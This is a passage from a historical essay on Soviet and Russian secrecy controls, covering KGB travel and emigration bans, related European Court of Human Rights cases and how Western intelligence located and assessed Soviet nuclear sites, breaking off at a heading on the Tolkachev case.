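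Limited access to other people's work probably hindered Soviet researchers more than paperwork did. In the early 1950s Vladimir Fridkin, an engineer at the Institute of Crystallography, built a Soviet photocopier. His colleagues used it to copy articles from foreign journals, and when the KGB found out, it had the machine dismantled and stopped its development, Harrison writes in *Secret Leviathan*. Scientists could also have trouble reading foreign publications in libraries. From the 1950s, 97 to 99 per cent of the literature added to the closed section of Leningrad's largest public library was foreign. To use the closed section of the Academy of Sciences library, a scientist needed a letter from an institute that carried an official seal and stated the exact research topic. These restrictions had more to do with censorship than with protecting weapons.

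Harrison and Zaksauskienė suggest that the clearance system may also have kept able people out of senior jobs by selecting for loyalty over talent, although they cannot measure the effect. In records mainly from the 1960s and early 1970s, they found no evidence that the KGB was interested in the costs of its controls. That had changed by 1988, when a newsletter of the KGB's economic counter-intelligence directorate called the checks for Form 3 useless and predicted a significant saving from ending them. The KGB largely gave them up that year, which removed about a million checks annually. Only months earlier, the government had issued the longest secrecy manual in Soviet history and made the KGB's interpretation of it binding on every ministry.

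## Travel bans and refused emigration

Holding a clearance counted against engineers who wanted to travel abroad. They could usually resign from a secret institute in an open city, but the state could still refuse to let them emigrate because of what they had learned there. Relatives of an engineer who applied to emigrate could also lose their own clearances.

### How officials approved a trip

Every Soviet citizen needed permission to go abroad, whether or not they knew any secrets. From the early 1960s, the KGB tried to limit how many scientists travelled. In 1963 it told its local branches to identify leading scientists whom foreign intelligence services might target, and to watch for "improper behaviour" that could lead to leaks.

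In October 1970, as contacts with the West were growing, the KGB's leaders approved what Lezina describes as the first comprehensive instruction on checking travellers. It also covered people who asked to give up Soviet citizenship.

When an institute wanted to send an engineer to a foreign conference, KGB officers and a department of the Interior Ministry searched their records. The officers had to find out which secrets the engineer really knew and had orders to limit how many people with such knowledge left the country. They looked more closely at anyone who had contacts with foreigners, wrote letters abroad, had tried to leave before or had already made several foreign trips. Some of these people could still go, but the KGB wanted to identify them so that it could study them more closely while they were away.

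The officers then assessed in writing whether the person should go. Formally, the Communist Party's foreign travel commissions decided on business trips, and the Interior Ministry decided on private ones. The commissions existed at city, provincial, republic and national level. But the KGB's advice was probably hard to ignore, because an official who overruled it would have had to answer for a traveller who did not come back.

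New regulations in 1983 dealt specifically with foreign travel by people who knew state secrets. The government first included rules on such travel in its general secrecy manual in 1987.

### Whom the KGB kept at home

Figures from Ukraine show how officials used these powers. They come from the KGB department that watched factories, institutes and other economic sites in the republic, and they give two reasons for refusing people permission to leave:

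| Reason for refusal | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Knowledge of secrets | 139 | 103 |
| Compromising information | 375 | 318 |
| Total | 514 | 421 |

Knowledge of secrets explained only about a quarter of the refusals in either year. The department counted people with something compromising on file separately from those who knew secrets, so secrecy was evidently not its main objection to them. Some of the 318 refusals in 1986 may still have been meant to protect secrets, since the KGB could have argued that such people were easier for a foreign service to recruit and might start looking for secrets once they came home. As with clearances, the system served to test political reliability at least as much as to prevent leaks.

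Some people who knew secrets were still allowed to travel abroad on business. In 1986, 2,822 people from Ukraine made business trips to capitalist and developing countries, and 188 of them knew secrets. Officials refused 103 people because they knew secrets, although that figure may include some private trips. Another 413 of the travellers, about 15 per cent, secretly worked for the KGB.

Officers seem to have paid little attention to the order to find out what secrets travellers knew. In the KGB's audit of February 1988, most travelling specialists with high clearances had no contact with secrets, so some people who were refused permission to leave because they supposedly knew secrets may have known none.

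### Refusing emigration

Emigration was a harder case for the state than foreign travel, because emigrants did not intend to return. People who were refused permission to leave became known as refuseniks. Many were Jews who had applied to move to Israel, and officials often told them they were refused because they knew state secrets.

An applicant could do little to dispute this, because the master list of secrets was itself secret. A chemist or programmer could not check whether their old work was on it.

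A relative's application to emigrate could end an engineer's career even before the 1987 manual made it a formal ground for denying clearance, so parents in defence work had a strong reason to talk their children out of applying. The KGB kept the rule in a new order of August 1988, while other parts of Soviet life were becoming more open. At a radio-measurement plant and institute in Vilnius in the late 1980s, KGB officers kept special watch on employees who planned to emigrate.

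Well-known scientists could wait for years. Benjamin Levich, a physical chemist and corresponding member of the Academy of Sciences, applied to leave for Israel in 1972. He lost his senior posts and could not leave until 1978. His best-known book had been available in English since 1962, though he may also have known secret information.

Alexander Lerner, a specialist in control systems, applied to emigrate in 1971 and also lost his job. Officials refused him on secrecy grounds, and he reached Israel only in 1988. By then any secrets from his work were at least sixteen years old. Some weapons information stays sensitive for that long, but much of what an engineer knows about computers and control equipment does not. Western scientists campaigned for both men, but an unknown engineer from a numbered institute could not count on the same help.

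### The Sharansky case

Anatoly Sharansky, who later took the first name Natan, was a young computer specialist at a Moscow institute for oil and gas. He applied to emigrate to Israel in 1973, and officials refused him on security grounds. He then became one of the refuseniks' main spokesmen. He spoke good English and interpreted for Sakharov at meetings with foreign journalists. In 1976 he helped found the Moscow Helsinki Group, which recorded Soviet violations of the human rights promises in the 1975 Helsinki agreement.

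The KGB arrested Sharansky in March 1977, and the authorities accused him of treason and spying for the United States. President Jimmy Carter publicly denied that Sharansky had ever worked for the CIA. In July 1978 a Moscow court convicted Sharansky and sentenced him to 13 years in prison and labour camps. The Soviet Union released him in a prisoner exchange in February 1986, almost nine years after his arrest. He crossed a bridge into West Berlin and went on to Israel.

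Officials kept Sharansky in the country to protect secrets, then accused him of betraying his country while he was living in Moscow. By the state's own account, the refusal had failed. Foreign journalists and diplomats lived in Moscow, and a refusenik had more reason to seek them out than someone who still hoped for a career. If Sharansky had known anything valuable, four years of waiting would have given him a grievance and many chances to pass the information on.

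When officials refused to let a former employee of a post-box institute emigrate because he knew state secrets, they implied that the institute did secret work. One such refusal was weak evidence, since even dairies had secret papers and officials could use secrecy as a pretext. A dozen refusals of people from the same institute would have been stronger evidence, and refuseniks knew one another and could compare their cases.

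When the state refused to let someone emigrate, citing secrecy drew attention to that person's workplace, but giving no reason made the refusal look arbitrary to foreign governments that were pressing it to let people go. The clearance rules avoided this problem, at least on paper, because they barred managers from telling rejected applicants that the KGB had turned them down.

### The case for a ban and the case against

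Supporters of travel bans argue that a leak through a person is irreversible because nobody can make an engineer forget a design or come home from abroad, whereas guards can search for a missing document and censors can stop a letter. An engineer can also answer questions and correct mistakes, so a foreign laboratory might learn more from one than from a stolen report.

Human rights lawyers mainly reply that a state has to show why a particular person is dangerous. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own, and governments may restrict this only where necessary, for example to protect national security. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said that a restriction must be the least intrusive one that would work. For example, it said that banning someone from leaving "merely on the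 ground" that they hold state secrets would fail this test. The committee meant this to cover permanent emigration as well as short visits.

Shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed, it passed a law on 20 May 1991 that still let officials refuse a passport for foreign travel to someone who knew secrets. But employers had to tell people about the restriction before giving them access, and both sides had to sign a written contract. Applicants could appeal to a government commission and then to a court. A Russian law of August 1996 replaced this one. For up to five years after someone last saw material in the top two grades of secrecy, officials could stop them from leaving the country. A commission could extend this limit to ten years.

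In January 1996, seven months before the new law, Russia had promised to go much further. As part of its application to join the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, it agreed to end "with immediate effect" its restrictions on travel by people who knew secrets, except those that other members generally accepted.

### A missile engineer and a launch officer

Arkadiy Bartik had worked since 1977 at Raduga, a state design bureau for rocket and space equipment. He resigned on 20 August 1996, the day after the new law came into force. His father, who lived in Germany, fell ill early the next year, and Bartik applied for a passport to visit him. On Raduga's recommendation, the passport office refused to issue one until 2001.

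Bartik appealed, and a government commission rejected his case without giving reasons. The Moscow City Court then asked other design bureaus whether the papers he had used were still sensitive, but got no answer. Its main evidence that the papers were still sensitive came from Raduga's deputy director for regime, the official in charge of security at the organisation that had asked for the ban. Bartik got his passport in October 2001 and moved to the United States.

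In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Bartik's right to leave the country. The judges accepted that the travel ban was lawful and that national security was a legitimate aim, but they could not see how the ban served that aim. They reasoned that in Soviet times the ban had worked together with censorship of letters, limits on emigration and a prohibition on meeting foreigners unsupervised. Once the state had given up those other controls, they reasoned, anyone who wanted to pass on a secret could do so without going abroad.

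Bartik's own secrecy pledges illustrate the change. In 1989 he promised not to visit embassies or contact foreigners without permission, but in 1994 he promised only to report personal contacts with foreigners. The judges also noted that he had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years in all, and awarded him €3,000.

The Russian government made a stronger case against Sergey Soltysyak, an army officer who had served at the Baikonur space launch site in Kazakhstan and knew about rocket tests. After he retired in 2004, officials refused him a passport. His father and brother lived in Kyiv, and other relatives lived in Latvia. Unlike Bartik, he had signed a contract accepting a five-year restriction, and he had received a 20 per cent pay rise for his access to secrets. The government also argued that it could not easily protect its citizens abroad, where foreign intelligence services or terrorists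 might obtain what he knew.

The judges rejected this argument in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), calling the danger of abduction "mere conjecture" because the government had never assessed the risk to Soltysyak himself. They found that Russia was by then the only Council of Europe member that still stopped people from travelling abroad privately because they had once known secrets. Officials had also set his ban to run until August 2009, eight months longer than the five years in his contract.

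The Court's reasoning is persuasive about someone who wants to betray secrets, since they can do so by telephone or by meeting a foreigner in Moscow, but less convincing about someone who doesn't want to but might be threatened or blackmailed abroad. The judges did not rule out that danger, but they expected officials to consider the person, the destination and the age of the information. The Russian courts had considered only whether the information was still classified.

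The rulings also leave more room for argument about emigration than about short visits. A foreign weapons laboratory has little chance to use the knowledge of an engineer who is visiting a sick parent for two weeks, but it could employ an emigrant for years. In 2011 Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine still delayed the emigration of people who had known secrets, though they allowed them to make private visits abroad. Even for emigrants, five or ten years is a long delay. The Soviet Union had let German specialists from its early nuclear programme go home after two years away from the work, though it had kept them out of weapons design.

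Russia left the law unchanged after two judgments. In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the Court criticised the government for this and found the same violation in the cases of several more applicants. One applicant had asked for a passport in 2005, and officials had refused until February 2009. According to the case record on Lexploria, a legal database, officials wrote in the refusal letter that his former employer had expressed no opinion.

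### Stricter rules since 2022

In 2022 the Council of Europe expelled Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russians soon lost the right to take new complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. The same year, Russia made it a crime for people banned from foreign travel because of their access to state secrets to leave the country. Until then, the authorities had mainly enforced the ban by refusing passports.

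In March 2023, The Moscow Times' *Russian Officials Face Almost Total Foreign Travel Ban* described an investigation which found that travel restrictions had spread well beyond people with access to secrets, without any apparent basis in law. Kremlin employees could no longer leave the country at all. A month earlier, the Kremlin's spokesman had denied that officials were under any such ban.

Since 11 December 2023, Russia has required people it bars from foreign travel, and those called up for military service, to surrender their passports within five working days. Officials cancel the passports of those who do not comply, RFE/RL reported. People can hand in their passports to the Interior Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, a consulate or the FSB, the KGB's main successor inside Russia. The authorities keep them until the ban ends or the passport expires, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe.

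Under a Russian decree of May 2024, people who know state secrets but may still travel must notify both the FSB and the foreign intelligence service at least 30 days before they leave the country (*Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB*, 2024). The decree covers members of parliament and heads of municipalities as well as people in weapons work.

Since February 2024 the Russian state has also been able to restrict foreign travel by defence lawyers who see top secret material, which they may need to do to represent a client accused of treason. By April 2025 the Justice Ministry was summoning some of these lawyers and telling them to surrender their passports or have them cancelled, according to The New Times' *Lawyers working on cases involving state secrets have been restricted* (2025). A lawyer who takes such a case may therefore have to give up foreign travel for years,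 which could make it harder for accused scientists to find a lawyer.

Scientists who stay at home also face more supervision since a law of June 2025 put the FSB in charge of overseeing their cooperation with foreign people and organisations. The government said the law would not affect scientific freedom. But Meduza's *Putin signs law giving FSB oversight of Russia's scientific collaboration abroad* (2025) noted that prosecutors had already brought a growing number of treason and secrecy cases against scientists, often over conference talks or articles in foreign journals.

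Russians can still lose a security clearance because of family ties. In January 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled against Sergei Pushkin, an officer whose son was studying abroad, holding that officials could withdraw clearance from anyone with a close relative who spent more than half the year outside Russia. The Moscow Times' *Russians With Relatives Living Abroad Could Lose Access to State Secrets* (2015) reports that the court saw no human rights violation because access to secrets was a privilege. But losing that privilege could end a career in defence work, as it could in Soviet times.

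By 2026 the authorities were prosecuting people over ordinary trips. A woman from Yekaterinburg had left a defence plant the year before and was banned from travelling abroad until 2030. While on holiday in the Russian resort of Sochi, she decided to take an excursion to Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia just across the border. Russians can go there without a foreign-travel passport, so confiscating hers would not have prevented the trip, but border guards stopped her and her case went to court. Kulikov (2026), in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, presented the case as a warning to everyone with a clearance and remarked that few people knew about the offence. A lawyer quoted by Orlov (2026) in the same newspaper said that the bans could also apply to court staff and defence contractors. In October 2026 a court in the Krasnodar region fined a former Interior Ministry employee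 200,000 roubles for trying to leave despite a ban, according to the legal news agency RAPSI.

The Russian government has hardened its position since the Soltysyak case, when it told the European Court of Human Rights that he could have visited Belarus or Ukraine on his ordinary identity document, without a travel passport. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* now warns that people with a security clearance can be prosecuted for travelling even to Belarus, Russia's closest ally.

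Leaving Russia is still legal for everyone else. In July 2026, Weigandt's *Schließt sich bald wieder der Eiserne Vorhang?* ("Will the Iron Curtain Soon Close Again?") described reports that all Russians might again need state permission to travel abroad. The Kremlin denied the reports.

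## How Western intelligence found and assessed the secret sites

The Soviet government could keep its own engineers in the country for decades, but most of the hundreds of German and Austrian specialists it brought in after the war eventually left. American and British intelligence officers began preparing for the specialists' return years in advance, and read their letters in the meantime. Later they photographed the secret sites from the air, estimated how much electricity the plants used and collected radioactive debris from Soviet tests.

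### The German specialists and their letters

The Interior Ministry recruited about 400 German scientists and technicians for nuclear work, according to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957). Some volunteered and others had little choice. The Moscow Times' *In Stalin's Bomb Laboratory, Dreams of Preservation* quotes an official at the institute in Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, as saying that the Germans "were invited in such a way that they could not refuse".

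The Sukhumi groups worked on separating uranium isotopes. Other Germans made uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow, designed reactors at Obninsk, or studied radiation biology at Laboratory B on Lake Sungul in the Urals. The missile industry had its own German colony on Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger north-west of Moscow, where rocket engineers worked for NII-88.

Police guards accompanied the German nuclear specialists whenever they left their compounds. The authorities also set up all-Soviet teams to work on the same problems. These teams received the Germans' results but seldom shared their own.

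Obninsk was an open site until 1948, when the authorities fenced it and let the Germans out only with escorts. Two scientists there went on strike, apparently hoping the police would send them home. Oleynikov (2000) writes in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that the authorities imprisoned both. One of them, Karl-Heinrich Riewe, was sentenced to 25 years in the camps and disappeared.

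The specialists could still write to their families, and Western analysts learned more from these letters than from spies in East German institutes. Henry Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how analysts used them. Lowenhaupt studied the Soviet nuclear programme at the CIA and wrote several articles about it for the agency's secret journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He was describing his own office's work to colleagues, and most of the cases he chose ended in success.

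In 1946 the uranium chemist Nikolaus Riehl could still give the real name of his town, Elektrostal, in his letters. Early the next year, four German scientists who had visited the Soviet Union for job interviews defected to the West, and Soviet security tightened. From then on, the specialists' letters were strictly censored and all carried the same return address, Post Box 1037P, Moscow.

The censors let the letter writers discuss the weather, which British analysts used in 1951 to look for the radiation biologists. They compared the weather described in the letters with charts for the same days and marked every part of the Soviet Union where it matched. After about a dozen comparisons, only a stretch of the Urals north and south of Sverdlovsk had matched every time.

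One of the biologists had also described his journey from Sukhumi. He spent 10 December in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow. Two days later he reached a large town, where he stayed overnight. The next day he travelled five hours by train and then two hours by bus to his destination. The analysts checked the timetables and found one good match, an afternoon train from Sverdlovsk to Kyshtym. They correctly concluded that the biologists, who were at Laboratory B, were within about 20 miles of Kyshtym.

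American and British analysts found the reactor group in a similar way. The group's letters mentioned a train journey of two and a half hours from Moscow, a river with good swimming and a market town half an hour away by bus. Only the station at Obninsk fitted this description. In August 1953 a Western military attaché photographed the site from the railway, including a chimney almost 210 feet high, of the kind reactors usually needed.

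Western intelligence could also identify an institute's suppliers despite its post-box number. The British learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, had orders to make 30 tonnes of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce 60 tonnes of uranium metal. The CIA then obtained a shipping document for three wagonloads of the calcium, addressed to Post Box 3, Elektrostal. This showed that the town had a uranium factory and that the Soviet Union was probably trying to build a large reactor to make plutonium.

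The Moscow telephone directory helped the CIA identify people linked to Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2. A 1944 newspaper clipping gave an address for the laboratory. CIA staff rearranged the whole 1951 directory by number and street address, and found three telephone numbers at that address. The directory listed several hundred people under those numbers, including Kurchatov and other leading nuclear physicists.

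### What they said when they came home

In the autumn of 1952 the authorities moved most of the nuclear specialists to Sukhumi, took them off secret work and let them publish research for the first time. The official cooling-off period was two years, but the first group did not reach Germany until the spring of 1955.

Western analysts had only the postmarks to confirm that the specialists were in Sukhumi. Then one of the specialists wrote to her aunt about an eclipse on 30 June 1954 that covered 97 per cent of the sun. The US Naval Observatory checked the time and extent, and both matched Sukhumi.

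When the German specialists returned to East Germany, the CIA tried to persuade them to come West. The best-known, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, did not respond, but many of their assistants did. Riehl defected as soon as he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, says the CIA's reports on the Germans' work came entirely from American and British interviews with people who returned in 1954 and 1955. Many of them had reasons to play down their help with the Soviet bomb, so the CIA's conclusion that they had not worked on weapons depended partly on their own accounts.

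The returnees' most valuable information was about gaseous diffusion, the method the Soviet Union then used to enrich uranium. A diffusion plant pumps uranium as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. Molecules containing the lighter isotope, U-235, get through slightly more often, so each stage slightly raises the share of U-235. The returnees explained how the nickel barriers worked and how the factory at Elektrostal made them.

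The authorities generally kept Germans out of the production plants, but in October 1948, when the first diffusion plant was failing, they brought in Hertz and two colleagues to help. Nobody told the three men the name of the place. They called it "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk they drank there every day. In 1955 the interviewers worked out that Kefirstadt was Verkh Neyvinsk, the American name for the closed city of Novouralsk.

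The Germans' knowledge therefore remained useful after the cooling-off period, because factories stay in place and their basic equipment may last for decades. Lowenhaupt thought that analysts could not have understood later photographs of the uranium plants without the Germans' help. But because of the delay, the returnees knew nothing about work the Soviet programme had started since 1952.

It also left the CIA with an outdated picture of Sungul. In a 1957 report based on research up to August 1956, the CIA said the site might be expanding into a major centre for research on radiation and health, but the weapons designers of Chelyabinsk-70 had already moved in. The analysts had located the site correctly and noticed the building work, but assumed the newcomers were doing the same sort of research as the Germans.

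### Balloons, spy planes and a fur hat

Few Germans had worked in Siberia, so the plants there were harder to find. In the mid-1950s the United States released balloons carrying cameras to drift across the Soviet Union. One came down in the Aleutian Islands with pictures of Krasnoyarsk-26, the site of a plutonium plant inside a mountain. The pictures showed a new city and what looked like a vast mine. A former prisoner of war had heard of many kilometres of concrete-lined tunnels there, and a Soviet defector thought the site was a uranium mine.

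The Soviet authorities gave away some locations by trying to hide them. The Interior Ministry regularly published a list of local administrative centres. In the 1950 edition, it dropped a village on the Techa, near the plutonium plant at Ozersk. By 1952, it had removed every centre in a large area near Krasnoyarsk.

The balloons drifted with the wind, but pilots could steer the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters. Its best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide, so analysts had to know where to look. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt describes how he chose the nuclear targets for the first flights over Siberia, in August 1957. His main target was an atomic site somewhere near Tomsk, a city closed to foreigners since January 1952.

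Western intelligence had reports about Tomsk from three people who had returned to West Germany. One had heard locals joke that the city should be called "Atomsk". Another had heard of an enterprise that made fillings for atomic weapons, but his interrogator doubted his memory and thought he might be mentally ill. The most convincing report came from a tailor who had altered uniforms for the officers in charge of a construction project north of the city. In the spring of 1949 he had seen about 12,000 prisoners pass through a camp bathhouse in eight days on their way to a fenced area, and his supervisor had told him the site would be an atomic plant.

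The CIA also had a fur hat from a man who had lived in Tomsk. Laboratory tests found traces of slightly enriched uranium on its surface. The traces contained no U-236, an isotope that forms in reactors and nuclear explosions, so the uranium had probably come from an enrichment plant. Lowenhaupt told the planners to look for one at the spot the tailor had described.

The U-2 photographed the site on 21 August. A fence enclosed about 40 square miles, which contained a power station, diffusion buildings, reactors, one of them already running, and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium. Lowenhaupt had been right about the location but only partly right about what was there. The hat had carried no plutonium, and he had thought the evidence was against a reactor. The photographs could not show when each building had started operating. The following spring, a defector who had served there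 in a construction battalion supplied many of the dates and the name of the new city, Berezki, or "Birch Woods", now Seversk.

Soviet publicity then helped to explain the reactors. In September 1958 Soviet delegates at a conference in Geneva showed a film about a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". They did not answer a question about its location, citing translation difficulties, and would not hand over the film, so American engineers photographed it from their seats.

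In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt explains how analysts measured the reactor from these pictures. They recognised the buildings from the U-2 photographs of Tomsk, which gave them the width of the reactor hall. A fuel rod hanging on one wall appeared in several shots, so they could use it to carry the scale from one picture to the next. They calculated that the core was 37 feet across and that its fuel rods stood about eight and a half inches apart, close to what they expected for a reactor designed to make plutonium. Soviet delegates had said the station turned 22 per cent of its heat into electricity, but the cooling towers suggested about 15 per cent, as if electricity were a by-product.

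The U-2 flights continued until 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down Gary Powers near Sverdlovsk after he had flown over the plutonium complex at Ozersk. Another U-2 had probably been there before him, since Lowenhaupt mentions a flight in July 1959 that found the area under cloud, although Bukharin calls Powers's aircraft the first to fly over the complex since work there began. Soon after Powers was shot down, Corona, the first American photographic satellite, made it possible to photograph the sites without risking a pilot.

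### Reading the Urals power grid

Diffusion plants need enormous amounts of electricity to run their pumps, and analysts hoped to use this power consumption to estimate how much uranium the plants enriched. The Soviet authorities had anticipated this and classified the power network of the Urals. The Americans had only two thorough studies of the network, both made by German military intelligence in 1944.

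In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a power engineer working for the CIA, found a photograph of the control room for the Urals grid in *Ogonyok*, a popular Soviet magazine. A wall diagram behind the controllers showed power stations and transmission lines, but someone had taped over the names and meters. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt says he badgered a sceptical Reeves into trying to read the diagram.

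Reeves began with a long panel in one corner. Its arrangement matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal of the lines from a hydroelectric station near Perm. From there he followed the lines to Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk. British engineers had visited two other power stations the year before and counted five generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the dots on two more panels.

The edge of the photograph cut off the lines running to Novouralsk. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals supplied the missing information. It mentioned a 102-mile line, supposedly from a northern power station to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from the station and reached only Novouralsk. He later estimated that he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, as well as prisoners' reports and balloon photographs.

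In April 1959 Reeves concluded that the enrichment plant was receiving 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 per cent. This was half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, received. A U-2 photographed the site that July, and the pictures suggested that his figure was only about 10 per cent too high.

Estimating a plant's uranium output from its electricity use required further assumptions. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which express how much a plant has separated the isotopes, whatever machines it uses. A diffusion plant drawing 1,000 megawatts all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). If it needed 2,500 kWh for each unit, it would produce about 3.5 million units. At 200 units per kilogram, that would be enough for about 17.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

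The result is only as accurate as the assumed efficiency. If the plant needed 3,500 kWh per unit, it would produce only 12.5 tonnes with the same power. Analysts could count transmission lines in a photograph but could not tell how well the barriers worked or how often the pumps broke down.

This problem appears throughout the official estimates that Bukharin quotes. In 1954 the CIA called the lack of evidence on enrichment capacity one of the most serious gaps in its knowledge of the Soviet programme. By 1965 it had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants but was still very unsure of their output. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises an estimate from about 1961 that Soviet plants had probably made the equivalent of 76,000 kg of weapon-grade U-235 by the middle of that year, a figure that looks more precise than the evidence behind it.

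Satellites made it easier to trace power lines, but clouds and haze still obscured the view. In one study of the Urals, the CIA searched the cloud-free parts of its satellite photographs for new industry that might account for a large amount of electricity, and found none.

### What the tests gave away

Nuclear tests were much harder to hide than factories. Earthquake instruments abroad picked up large tests near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, but could not locate any single one to within 30 miles. To plan the August 1957 U-2 flights, Lowenhaupt had an expert average the estimated positions of the five largest tests. A U-2 crossed that point on 22 August and passed directly over the test site, four hours before an aircraft dropped a half-megaton bomb there.

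Atmospheric tests also sent radioactive particles around the world. The United States collected them and compared them with debris from its own bombs, whose designs it knew. Bukharin writes that American scientists could use this comparison to work out a Soviet bomb's power, materials and efficiency, and some of its design features. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, came several years earlier than American experts had expected. But from then until the end of 1962, they detected and correctly described many of the main steps in Soviet weapons design.

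The 1963 treaty that moved testing underground was a serious setback for Western intelligence. Two years later the CIA admitted that its estimates of Soviet weapons technology depended almost entirely on tests up to 1962. Some underground explosions still leaked radioactive gas until Soviet engineers learned to contain it.

Soviet officials took other precautions against foreign observation. Crews at test sites prepared bombs under tents, and couriers carried the most sensitive production figures by hand. Most messages between the plants and Moscow went by landline or microwave link, which were harder for American listening stations to intercept than short-wave radio. In 1973 the government created a commission to coordinate defences against technical spying.

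### The score by 1965

By 1965, American analysts had identified every Soviet plutonium and enrichment centre, the Sarov laboratory, and the warhead plants at Lesnoy, Trekhgorny and Zarechny. They sometimes found a site years before they understood its purpose. The CIA knew of Lesnoy by 1959, for example, but learned what it did only later.

Bukharin doubts that the CIA knew in the 1960s about some institutes and factories in Moscow, Sverdlovsk, Novosibirsk and Gorky (now Nizhny Novgorod) that developed or made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. From the air, they would have looked like ordinary industrial buildings. A big-city institute concealed by a post-box number could therefore be harder to identify than a plant in a forest, which needed power lines, a railway and a town for its workers.

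### The centrifuges that analysts missed

The biggest American mistake concerned Novouralsk, whose power supply Reeves had carefully worked out. Soviet engineers were replacing gaseous diffusion with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas rapidly in a cylinder so that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Centrifuges can do the same work with far less electricity.

Western intelligence knew that Soviet laboratories had experimented with centrifuges. At Sukhumi, the German physicist Max Steenbeck ran a centrifuge group of more than 60 people, and an Austrian prisoner of war, Gernot Zippe, led its experiments. In March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with an ultimatum to separate uranium by 1 April or stop work, and the group succeeded on 21 March.

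In 1955 a returned prisoner who had worked on the project described it to the CIA. He also reported that one of the Germans had said nobody could expect to use the centrifuge on an industrial scale. Zippe returned to the West in 1956 and briefed American officials in Washington early the next year, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). They then hired him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia, where he showed that his short, simple machine performed well.

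By February 1960 American officials also knew that centrifuge plants could be hard to find. According to a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, a small plant able to make enough uranium for a few bombs would use only about four megawatts and fit in a modest building. The study was about countries without nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning applied to the Soviet Union.

In a July 1964 estimate, American intelligence judged that "significant U-235 production by the ultracentrifuge and other methods is unlikely", citing the size of the Soviet diffusion plants. This was sensible, since a country that had just spent so much on one method might be slow to adopt another. But the plants were also expensive to run, which gave Soviet engineers good reason to want a replacement.

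A pilot centrifuge plant had been running at Novouralsk since 1957. The first part of a much larger plant opened there by 1962, and the whole plant was in full operation in 1964, the year of the estimate. According to Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, the change from diffusion to centrifuges began in 1964 and was complete by the early 1990s. In September 1969, American analysts still regarded even Soviet experiments with centrifuges as speculative, according to *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of their top secret report.

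By the same arithmetic, analysts who estimated output from electricity use could then be badly wrong. If centrifuges use 100 kWh per unit of separative work, a plant needs only 40 megawatts to make 17.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year. An analyst who saw a 40-megawatt supply and assumed the plant used diffusion would expect 0.7 tonnes.

A site with both kinds of machine could be just as hard to assess. If Novouralsk had kept drawing 1,000 megawatts but switched a tenth of it to centrifuges, the diffusion machines would have made almost 16 tonnes a year and the centrifuges nearly 44. An analyst would have seen no change in the power supply and still estimated 17.5 tonnes, though the real capacity had more than tripled. Better photographs of the power lines would not have corrected the error. These are round numbers for illustration, and a real plant might have made less enriched fuel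 for power stations instead.

### Zippe's patent and Moscow's silence

After his return, Zippe applied for a patent on the short centrifuge. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, considered this plagiarism. In a memoir that Bukharin quotes, Sinev recalled that the nuclear leadership decided "to keep quiet" so as not to show that it was working on the new method. For the same reason, the Soviet Union could not patent the design abroad. Another engineer on the project complained bitterly about the damage to morale and the economic loss.

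It is hard to say who had the better claim to the design. Sinev said the Germans' three-metre machine was impractical and his own team had made it work. Zippe said he had spent two years in Leningrad developing shorter machines with Soviet colleagues. According to Oleynikov, Zippe applied with the agreement of Vasily Yemelyanov, the Soviet representative at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

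Soviet silence hid the fact that the country was building centrifuges by the thousand, but it could not protect the basic design, which Zippe had already explained to the Americans. Zippe could not have revealed the scale of production, because he left the country before even the pilot plant opened. The authorities had taken him off the work in about 1954 and kept him in a camp in Kiev for two years.

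The cooling-off period protected the new machines at Novouralsk better than it had protected diffusion. American analysts knew where the plant was, how its older machines worked and roughly how much power it used, and they had photographed its roofs. To learn that new machines were running inside, they needed someone who had been there recently. Bukharin blames the gaps in American knowledge on a shortage of such sources, and the KGB controlled staff and visitors to prevent the West from finding any.

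## Adolf Tolkachev: a leak from inside a radar institute

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer with a top secret clearance at a Moscow radar institute, copied documents for the CIA from 1979 until the KGB arrested him in June 1985. American analysts had no recent source inside the plant at Novouralsk, which is why they missed the centrifuges there.

*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) is the most detailed account by an insider. Royden, a former senior CIA counter-intelligence officer, worked from files that are still secret. He is precise about what Tolkachev delivered and when, but he plainly admired the operation, and outsiders cannot check most of what he wrote. The journalist David Hoffman later obtained 944 pages of declassified CIA papers for a book on the case.

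### Fourteen months of notes

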